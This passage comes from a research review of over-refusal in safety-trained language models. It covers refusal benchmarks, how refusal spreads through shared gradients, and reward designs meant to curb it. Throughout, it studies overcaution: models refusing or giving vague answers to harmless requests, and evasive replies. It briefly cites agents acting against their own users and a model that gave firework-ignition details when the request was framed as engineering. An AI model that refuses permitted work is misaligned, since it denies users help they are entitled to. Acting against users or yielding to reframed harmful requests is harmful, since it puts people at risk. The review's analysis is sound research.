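XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant. A vague reply that leaves out everything useful therefore gets the same score as a good one. RefusalBench counts partial answers separately. Across 18 models, 20% of responses to harmless prompts were refusals, and another 18% were softer failures, mostly partial answers.

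Even a partial-answer category doesn't measure safety margin. A linear penalty rewards extra margin, so a model trained with it could give increasingly vague answers without refusing anything.

In most tests, each question also starts a new conversation, but earlier messages can change the result. Jordan asked models for 60 negative opinions about types of institution, such as which one least deserves its reputation. Opus 5 answered 29% of the requests when asked directly and 66% when it first received a more extreme version, which it usually refused. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same procedure cut the rate from 25% to 2%.

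A better measurement would score both the usefulness and the cost of every response. For each harmless prompt, experts could write a checklist of what a good answer needs, and judges could record how much of it each response covers. A cost model could then measure the response's safety margin. It should be a different cost model from the one used in training, whose errors the chatbot may have learned to exploit, and human labels should set its zero point. The results for two models might look like this, with invented numbers:

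| Model | Refusals | Checklist covered in other responses | Average safety margin in other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 85% | 1 |
| B | 5% | 50% | 5 |

These models would look equally cautious by refusal count, but model B leaves out much more of what users need. The sign of over-caution is a larger safety margin combined with lower coverage on the same prompts. A large margin alone isn't a fault, since a complete answer about baking bread may also have one.

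Researchers could test the effect of the penalty's shape by training two copies of one model, one with a hinge on each response and the other with a linear penalty. Both copies would use the same prompts, cost model and rule for setting the weight. The researchers would repeat the measurement at several weights and at several points during training. If the theory is right, a higher weight should push the linear copy from A towards B, while the hinge copy should change much less once its responses are safely within the limit.

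## Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A hinge penalty on each response doesn't reward a model for refusing a harmless request, but the model can still learn to refuse it because the same parameters produce its responses to harmful and harmless prompts. An update that makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse prompts that it represents similarly, even if every training label is correct.

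Three 2026 studies examine this spread. They mainly use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses, so errors in a cost model can't explain the refusals.

### How one update changes other prompts

Suppose the log odds that a model refuses a prompt are the sum of up to three adjustable numbers. The "base" number is always included, the "word" number is added if the prompt contains an alarming word such as "kill", and the "intent" number is added if the user means harm. The base starts at −4 and the other two at 0, so the model initially has a 1.8% chance of refusing any given prompt.

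A question about killing a neighbour involves all three numbers, one about killing a Python process involves only the base and the word, and one about hurricanes involves only the base. Training the model to refuse the neighbour question raises all three numbers equally, so when the log odds of refusal rise by 3 on that question, they rise by 2 on the Python question and by 1 on the hurricane question.

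| Log odds on the neighbour question | Refuses neighbour question | Refuses Python question | Refuses hurricane question |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (before training) | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| +4 | 98.2% | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| +8 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 50.0% |

Every label is correct, but nothing in the training data keeps the base and word numbers from rising. Training on a helpful answer to the Python question would push both back down, and the intent number would then separate the two prompts.

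Language models have far more parameters, but a similar rule holds for small updates. Let g(x) be the gradient of the log probability of refusing prompt x. One training step on refusing x, with learning rate η, changes the log probability of refusing another prompt x′ by about η g(x′)·g(x). Refusal therefore spreads more to prompts whose gradients are more similar to g(x).

### Refusal probability during fine-tuning

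*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked how refusals spread to harmless prompts as three small models were fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B came to respond safely to more than 90% of toxic prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper also tracked the total probability of a fixed list of refusal phrases. On the prompt "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", that total reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, even though the quality of the model's responses did not decline. The figure may be too high, because the list includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", so a response that starts with the longer phrase counts twice.

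The paper then estimated how strongly training on one prompt changes the model's first-token predictions on another, using 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. This measure was high between toxic prompts and lookalikes throughout training. It captures the size of the effect but not its direction, so it can't show on its own that the effect is towards refusal. The evidence for that direction is the simultaneous rise in refusals of both kinds of prompt.

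The paper's remedy, DCR (Discernment via Contrastive Refinement), adds a stage before safety training and leaves the safety training itself unchanged. This stage trains the model's earlier layers to represent toxic prompts and harmless lookalikes differently, while the later layers stay frozen. The table compares DCR with standard training and with a version of standard training that adds harmless lookalikes to the data.

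| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered: standard | With added lookalikes | With DCR | Safe responses to toxic prompts: standard | With DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

Adding lookalikes with correct answers helped only one of the three models on this test, while DCR helped all three. But DCR also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, from 45% to 39%.

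DCR did less well when Chen and colleagues retested it on other models and compared it with fine-tuning that already included harmless lookalikes. DCR raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that Gemma-7B answered from 58% to 63%, but lowered the share on XSTest's harmless prompts from 81% to 72%.

### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked at which parts of a harmful prompt a model learns to refuse. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the harmless content. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They called these harmless remainders "refusal triggers" and kept only those that GPT-4o would answer.

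GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels, each further from the original. At the furthest level, the filing-cabinet request is only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

Before fine-tuning, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused at most 4% of the triggers or their rewrites. After fine-tuning with a weight of 0.2 on refusing harmful prompts and 0.8 on answering harmless ones, it refused 71% of the triggers. For rewrites increasingly distant from the triggers, the rate fell from 71% to 64% and then 45%. Refusals therefore spread far beyond the training prompts, but become less frequent as the content changes.

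The remedy is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and use them as the harmless half of the training data. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 such pairs. The table shows the results for the same Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals: ordinary chat (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals: school maths (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
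| Refusals: OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts not refused (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The triggers greatly reduced over-refusal but also reduced safety somewhat. All three refusal rates here are above the original model's, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below that rate.

The Alpaca run may also be an unusually weak baseline. Refusing 96% of school maths problems is strange for a model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* used nearly as many instructions from the same dataset, and the refusal probability on its hurricane prompt reached only about 10%.

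A better comparison replaced the triggers with their more distant rewrites. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% with the original triggers to 55% with the second-level rewrites and 60% with the third-level ones. Harmless examples therefore seem to limit the spread best when they closely resemble the harmful ones. However, this close resemblance also weakens safety slightly. The model failed to refuse 8.0% of harmful prompts with the original triggers, compared with about 4% with either set of rewrites.

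### When harmful prompts pull harmless ones towards refusal

Chen and colleagues' October 2026 study included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from the start. Its training data had 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers, and 100 of these harmless lookalikes with answers, half of them from OR-Bench-Hard. After plain fine-tuning on this data, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 66% of other OR-Bench-Hard prompts, up from 26%, but Gemma-7B answered 58%, down from 62%.

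To explain how this can happen, Chen and colleagues define a model's preference for refusing a harmless prompt:

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

Let ḡ be the average gradient of the training loss on harmful prompts. Let g_r and g_h be the gradients of the loss for refusing the harmless prompt and for answering it. After one small step on the harmful prompts, m changes by about:

η (g_r − g_h)·ḡ

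Training a model to refuse harmful prompts strengthens its preference for refusing a harmless prompt if learning to refuse the harmful prompts has more in common with learning to refuse the harmless one than with learning to answer it.

Chen and colleagues split this product into two terms. A comes from the "refusal subspace", the ten directions that best capture the gradients from harmful prompts, and R comes from all remaining directions. If A > |R|, the product is positive and a small enough step must increase the preference for refusal.

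The harmful gradients fit into so few directions partly because refusals are worded alike, but the harmful prompts also contribute. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten directions captured 78% of the gradients' energy (their total squared size) when harmful prompts had refusals as targets. The figure was 57% when ordinary prompts had the same refusals as targets, and 29% when they had helpful answers.

They tested the condition on 200 harmless lookalikes outside the training data, using three models, five random seeds and a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. It held for 70.3% to 83.7% of the prompts, and this share did not decline over training. The first-order formula may predict a move towards refusal for a larger share of prompts, because A + R can be positive even when A is smaller than |R|.

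The formula is much worse at predicting how far each prompt moves. When Chen and colleagues took an actual step on the harmful prompts, the rank correlation between predicted and observed changes was only 0.24 to 0.37, which suggests that the prediction accounts for about 6% to 14% of the variation in rank. The formula should be almost exact for a small enough step, so either the steps were too large for a linear approximation or numerical errors obscured the changes.

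Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish which prompts the model ends up refusing, because these steps used only harmful prompts. Actual training also includes helpful answers, which push the model towards answering. Plain fine-tuning lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's average preference for refusal on harmless lookalikes from 0.215 to −0.093, so the helpful examples outweighed the harmful ones on average. Chen and colleagues describe their condition as sufficient for a push towards refusal and don't claim it is the only cause of over-refusal.

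Their remedy, GOAL, trains the model to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes differently, as DCR does. It also removes the refusal-subspace component from each update that teaches a helpful answer to a lookalike.

For 69.5% to 76.1% of the prompts tested, the removed part of the helpful update would have raised the probability of a refusal by more than that of the helpful answer. Yuan and colleagues found a similar entanglement in preference training.

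Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 77% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts with GOAL, compared with 66% after plain fine-tuning. The share rose from 58% to 70% for Gemma-7B and from 59% to 73% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. Safety scores stayed about the same or improved. The newer Qwen3-8B, which already answered 86% after plain fine-tuning, gained almost nothing.

Human reviewers also rated responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat to 200 harmless prompts. With GOAL, unwarranted refusals fell from 21.5% to 10%, and the share of responses that were both helpful and correct rose from 66.5% to 76%, so the method didn't simply replace refusals with empty answers.

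Without the representation training, removing the refusal subspace raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's OR-Bench-Hard rate from 66% to 72%, while removing ten random directions lowered it to 60%. This is good evidence that the refusal subspace plays a part in over-refusal.

### Would a loss that stops also stop the spread?

If the loss stops changing the model once it safely refuses a harmful prompt, further training on that prompt should not make the model refuse more of the other prompts. If the loss keeps rewarding firmer refusals, the spread should continue. This is an inference, because none of the three studies varied the shape of the loss while keeping everything else the same.

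Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p(refusal) on harmful prompts. As a function of the log odds of refusal, this is the logistic loss, whose gradient shrinks as the log odds rise but never reaches zero. In the three-number example, training with a hinge loss with its threshold at +4 would stop at the table's second row, where the model refuses the Python question 79% of the time. With a linear loss, whose gradient is constant, going from the second row to the third would take half as many steps as reaching the second. With the logistic loss, it would take about 47 times as many steps as reaching the second. The extra spread of refusals could therefore be too slow to matter in a short training run with a logistic loss, but it would be fast with a linear loss.

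A hinge would not prevent most of the spread to the Python question in this example, because most of it happens before the threshold is reached. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, the refusal probability on the hurricane prompt rose in the early and middle phases of training, when a hinge would probably still have been active on many harmful prompts. A hinge would also keep producing updates on any harmful prompt that the model never learns to refuse reliably.

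Chen and colleagues found that their condition holds throughout training, but this doesn't show how much over-refusal the later part of training adds, because the condition doesn't depend on the size of the updates. If the harmful gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its original size, A and R shrink by the same factor, and A is still greater than |R|.

Chen and colleagues also halved the weight on harmful prompts. Llama-2-7B-Chat then answered 69% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts instead of 66%, but its safety score on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 86%. This doesn't test a hinge either, because a lower weight weakens the training signal from every harmful prompt, including those the model still answers, whereas a hinge removes the signal only from prompts the model already refuses.

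Xue and colleagues also trained the Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning, using a rule that checks whether a response is harmful. Under this rule, a firmer refusal presumably earns nothing extra. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the model refused none of the school maths problems, compared with 96% after supervised fine-tuning, but it still refused 98.5% of OR-Bench-Hard. The shape of the reward may not explain the difference on maths, because reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in training on the model's own responses and adding a KL penalty.

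A direct test would be to stop training on each harmful prompt once the model reliably refuses it, then compare the model's over-refusal rate with that of an equally safe model trained normally.

If the inference is right, a linear penalty on cost causes over-refusal both by rewarding extra safety margin and by continuing to strengthen refusals of harmful prompts, which then spread to harmless ones. A hinge on each response reduces that spread but doesn't eliminate it, so a hinge-trained model would probably still over-refuse somewhat, even with a perfect cost model.

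### Misuse training and the behaviour of agents

simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, applies a similar idea to AI agents. The post, published on 22 November, conjectures that training a model to resist determined attempts at misuse makes it "paranoid" about anything close to a forbidden topic, to the point of acting against its own user. The incident in the title involved simeon_c's cofounder, Davidad. The post blames misuse safeguards for it but doesn't describe what the agents did, or compare them with agents trained without those safeguards.

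simeon_c also points out that incidents are concentrated around cybersecurity, where safeguards are strict. But agents working on cybersecurity often have tools for breaking into systems, so the same misbehaviour could do more damage there and attract more attention, whatever its cause.

Part of the conjecture is plausible, because updates from training on a forbidden topic can also change behaviour on nearby ones. But the three studies above measured only refusals, and declining a task is very different from acting against the person who set it.

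The post proposes experiments but reports no results. One would measure misbehaviour on prompts that range from cybersecurity to unrelated subjects. Another would vary the safeguards trained into a model and the strictness of the filters around it. simeon_c suspects, with low confidence, that filters alone could cause the problem, because they can shut down an agent mid-task. An external filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so shared updates could explain that effect only if developers also trained the model with the filters running.

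## Training methods that cap the reward for safety or pay for answering

Chatbot developers have tried two remedies for over-refusal. One is to remove or cap the reward for safety margin, as a hinge penalty does. The other is to reward the model for answering harmless requests. A hinge penalty alone can't stop refusals from spreading to harmless requests. Most published methods combine the two remedies and also change the training data.

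### Evasive assistants and Llama 2

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an early chatbot on two sets of human preferences, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Preference models learned to predict these preferences, and their score for a response was its reward. The reward has no threshold below which further reductions in harm stop counting. If people prefer the more harmless of two safe replies, that reply scores higher, so the training rewards extra safety.

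The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, attributes this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful inputs. The new goal was an assistant that would still refuse unethical requests, but would always engage with the user and explain its refusals.

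A hinge penalty, which applies only when a reply's score falls outside a set limit, might not have prevented this evasiveness. When crowdworkers rank an evasive reply above a careful one, the preference model learns to score the evasive reply higher. A hinge removes the incentive to be evasive only if both replies score within the limit.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chatbot, describes a reward that switches between two scores:

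- the safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15
- the helpfulness score, otherwise

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and training uses a rescaled version of their log odds, log(x/(1 − x)). On untagged prompts, raising the safety score above 0.15 adds no further reward, much as under a hinge. On tagged prompts, which the developers thought might elicit unsafe responses, the reward depends only on the safety score. The log odds keep the incentive strong near the top of the scale, since raising the safety score from 0.95 to 0.99 raises its log odds from 2.9 to 4.6. If a harmless question is tagged and the safety model scores a refusal highest, the chatbot learns to refuse it.

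The threshold also misses many unsafe responses to untagged prompts. In Meta's tests, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe responses scored above it.

The final model's win rate against ChatGPT was more than 60%, with GPT-4 as the judge. But the 70B version often refused XSTest's harmless questions, even without a system prompt. When Meta tested adding more safety data, the model became more conservative on harmless prompts, including one about a dessert called "sex in a pan". That test varied the data rather than the reward formula, so it is early evidence that the training mix matters.

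### Rule Based Rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced most human safety rankings at OpenAI with explicit rules. A grader model estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains disallowed content". The reward is:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

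Most of the φ terms are these probabilities, and each w is a weight. The rules depend on whether the model should refuse the prompt, respond with extra care (as with self-harm) or comply. Refusing a prompt that the model should answer lowers the reward.

Because every φ lies between 0 and 1, the rules can add only a limited amount to the reward. A response that clearly contains no disallowed content gains almost nothing by becoming vaguer, so the formula gives very little reward for extra safety margin. It also rewards answering, so it uses both remedies.

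To choose the weights, Mu and colleagues generated responses of known quality and minimised a hinge loss over pairs in which response a is better than response b:

max(0, 1 + total reward of b − total reward of a)

This hinge loss depends on the score margin between two responses, not on the amount of harm in either one. Suppose a harmful answer scores 3 points higher than an ideal refusal on helpfulness. The refusal must then score at least 4 points higher on the rules, which puts its total at least 1 point ahead. Once it does, the pair stops affecting the weights.

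Hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones, though sometimes also to more safety. This is consistent with the idea that too large a reward for safe behaviour causes over-caution, but the hand-set weights also used fewer features, which may have contributed to the over-refusal.

The table compares three large models. Members of the research team judged the responses for the first two columns, and automatic grading produced the last two.

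| Safety training | Safe responses | Harmless prompts not refused | XSTest prompts not refused | Safe responses to unsafe WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 96.0% |

Training with the rules nearly eliminated over-refusal, but training with human data produced a safer model. The models also differed in their fine-tuning data. Mu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on a smaller model by adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data and changing nothing else. Over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points. When they did the same with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, over-refusal fell by 10 points and safety improved.

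The quality of the grader also matters. On prompts that should be answered, the smallest grader gave a worse response a higher reward than the ideal response in 33% of comparisons, compared with 1.5% for the largest. Over-refusal fell as the grader got larger.

In the first run with human data, the model refused every harmless prompt in the test set. Human safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one because only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad example. The reward model then scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues added a refusal to the bad examples for every harmless prompt and retrained with the same reward formula. The corrected model, which is the one in the table, over-refused about 15% of the time.

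They also varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, with the rules held fixed. The main runs used about equal numbers. Raising the share of refusal prompts made the model safer but also increased over-refusal. Since only the ratio changed, this is direct evidence that prompt mix affects over-refusal. Adding the rules to the outdated reward model, by contrast, reduced both unsafe responses and over-refusal.

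### Safe-completions

Rule Based Rewards depend on first deciding whether a prompt should be refused. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025; not the Yuan group that described gradient entanglement) argue that this makes models brittle. OpenAI's o3, which learned to refuse this way, gave full technical details for igniting a firework material when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

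Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the response instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A response that fully complies with the content policy gets a safety score of 1, and a severe violation gets 0. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. Once safety reaches 1, only helpfulness can raise the reward, so a larger safety margin does not increase it.

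An invented example shows how the product treats four responses to the same request:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with risky details | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Careful answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The product is robust to false alarms. If the grader mistakenly gave the careful answer a safety score of 0.2, that answer would still earn 0.14, more than the bare refusal. Under a hinge with a high weight, a mistake that large could make the refusal score higher.

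The drawback is that small violations reduce the reward only slightly. If the risky answer's safety score were 0.8 instead of 0.3, its reward would be 0.8, which is higher than the careful answer's. If no careful answer existed, the risky answer would earn more than a bare refusal even with a safety score of 0.3. It would still earn less than the refusal with alternatives, so rewarding useful refusals also protects safety.

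Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completions model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the rest. Among safe responses, its helpfulness on a four-point scale was slightly higher for benign and dual-use prompts and more than 1 point higher for malicious ones.

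Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower for safe completion.

These results are only indirect evidence about over-refusal. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where refusing is usually correct and the improvement came from better refusals. On benign prompts, a bare refusal gets the lowest helpfulness grade, so a higher average could come from fewer refusals or from fuller answers. The two models also differed in more than the reward, because safe-completion training first teaches the model to choose between answering directly, answering in general terms and refusing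 with alternatives.

### SEAR and SAVeR²

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and two methods from 2026 score that reasoning in opposite ways. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, reward a model for reasoning harmfully and then answering safely. They argue that exploring the harmful reading of an ambiguous prompt helps the model judge whether the prompt is really harmful. Their method, SEAR, uses three rewards:

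- reasoning about a harmful prompt: min(harm score, 0.3)
- answer to a harmful prompt: 1 − harm score
- response to a harmless prompt: helpfulness score

The cap of 0.3 applies to harmful reasoning, not to safety. The answer reward still increases with safety margin until the harm score reaches zero, though an answer with a harm score of 0.05 can gain at most another 0.05. The answer reward does not discourage a bare refusal of a harmful prompt. On harmless prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness, so safety margin does not increase it.

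Half of the training prompts are harmless, which keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. About a tenth of these harmless prompts come from OR-Bench and look harmful, and the rest are ordinary instructions.

Kim and Kumar combine resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless lookalikes into one score between 0 and 1. SEAR's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930, and a baseline that rewarded only the safety of the answer on harmful prompts scored 0.892. Both used the same starting model and training prompts, so the harmless prompts can't explain the gain of 0.038, and the experiment doesn't test what would happen without them. The combined score is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours models with uneven scores. For example, scores of 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.906, while two scores of 0.9 give 0.9.

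An earlier version of SEAR added the two rewards for harmful prompts together and applied the total to the whole response. Even with the cap in place, the model's reasoning became steadily more harmful, including on harmless prompts, and its answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reward reasoning that stays free of harmful content. On a harmful prompt, the reward is the sum of four grades:

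safety reasoning + non-maliciousness + consistency + usefulness

Each grade has a maximum of 1, and consistency means that the reasoning and the answer agree. Once a response is entirely non-malicious, extra safety margin earns nothing. On benign prompts that look harmful, the reward is:

correct judgement that the prompt is harmless + consistency + usefulness

A refusal does badly on all three. The table shows the effect of adding these benign prompts and their rewards. The middle columns give the percentage of harmless prompts refused, and the safety score is the average of two tests.

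| Model | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average refusals | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SAVeR² without benign prompts | 42 | 36 | 65 | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with benign prompts | 10 | 18 | 39 | 22.3 | 96.0 |

The benign prompts halved over-refusal and lowered safety by 3 points. They came from FalseReject, but the largest drop in over-refusal was on XSTest, so the model did more than learn one test's style. The model still refused nearly five times as many harmless prompts as it had before safety training.

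The middle row is the most informative about caps because every safety grade had a maximum, yet over-refusal rose tenfold. That run also rewarded correct answers to maths, coding and general-knowledge questions, so ordinary harmless tasks didn't prevent the rise either. Part of the rise may come from a warm-up stage that trained the model on 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Sun and colleagues added the benign prompts and their rewards at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

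### Paying for "I don't know"

Unlike these experiments, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varies only the reward for declining to answer. It does so on factual questions, where a bad answer is false rather than harmful. The reward starts at +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention such as "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If abstaining earns a, answering is better when p is above (1 + a)/2. The table gives this break-even probability and the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a question-answering test, when the model can consult retrieved documents. The first row shows a two-valued reward that treats abstentions as wrong answers.

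| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 60.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

Every increase in the reward for declining to answer made the model decline more often. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 increased the abstention rate by 9.7 points, 6.1 of which replaced correct answers. The effect of that last increase resembles over-refusal under a linear penalty.

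The experiment is the most controlled evidence here that rewarding a model for declining makes it decline when it should answer. However, it varies the size of a reward rather than the shape of a penalty, and factual questions are easier to grade than dangerous ones.

In the same paper, Wei and colleagues found that abstention can spread to a subject outside the training data. They trained one model with TruthRL and another with R-Tuning, a supervised method that teaches a model to say "I don't know" to training questions it never got right in 256 attempts. Both were trained on CRAG, which isn't a maths test. On school maths problems, the R-Tuning model abstained 91% of the time, while the TruthRL model abstained 3% of the time and got 85% right. The difference could come from the reward, since R-Tuning has no penalty for abstaining needlessly, or from reinforcement learning itself.

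### Removing one reward or adding another

In the first example of a linear penalty, an ordinary answer to a harmless request scored 9 and a refusal scored 10. To make the answer score higher, the developer could switch to a hinge, which needs no bonus at any penalty weight, or add a bonus of more than 1 point for answering. The bonus has to grow with the penalty weight λ, because the answer scores 8 + λ and the refusal scores 1 + 9λ. It must exceed 8λ − 7, which is 33 points at a weight of 5.

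Large bonuses also make labelling mistakes more harmful. If someone labels a harmful prompt as harmless, a full answer with a cost of +4 loses 20 points from the penalty at that weight but gains 33 from the bonus. Removing the reward for safety margin is therefore the cleaner solution in theory, if the cost model is accurate.

The evidence is stronger for rewarding answers than for capping the reward for safety, mainly because researchers have tested how rewarding answers affects over-refusal. Adding rules that penalise needless refusals cut over-refusal by 16 points with everything else fixed, and SAVeR²'s benign prompts and rewards cut it by 25 points. No study discussed here removes only the reward for safety margin and then measures over-refusal. RePO removes that reward with a per-response hinge, but its tests didn't include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The closest evidence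 is from TruthRL, where lowering the abstention reward from 0.5 to 0 recovered many correct answers.

SAVeR² also suggests that a cap alone isn't enough to prevent over-refusal, which reached 48% with every safety grade capped. Rewarding answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can also counter refusals that spread from the harmful prompts.

### Prompt mix and penalty shape

The largest changes in over-refusal came from changing the training data. Mu and colleagues reduced it from 100% to about 15% by balancing the examples that trained their reward model, and their experiment with the ratio of prompts shows that this ratio matters even when the reward is fixed. No published change to the shape of a penalty has had a measured effect close to that size.

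But even the right mix of prompts won't stop a model from refusing harmless requests if the reward scores refusals highest on them, as a linear penalty can, because adding more of these requests would then further train the model to refuse. Harmless prompts helped in SAVeR² because its reward for them favours answering. The most important property of the reward may be which response it scores highest on a harmless prompt, and a hinge, a product or a separate helpfulness reward can all score the answer highest.

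The kind of harmless prompt matters too. Maths and coding problems didn't prevent over-refusal in SAVeR². Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can help more when the model also learns to represent the two differently, as in DCR and GOAL.

Researchers comparing a hinge with a linear penalty could measure both effects by training each model with and without harmless lookalikes. If the theory is right, the lookalikes should reduce over-refusal under the hinge but increase it under a linear penalty with a high enough weight.
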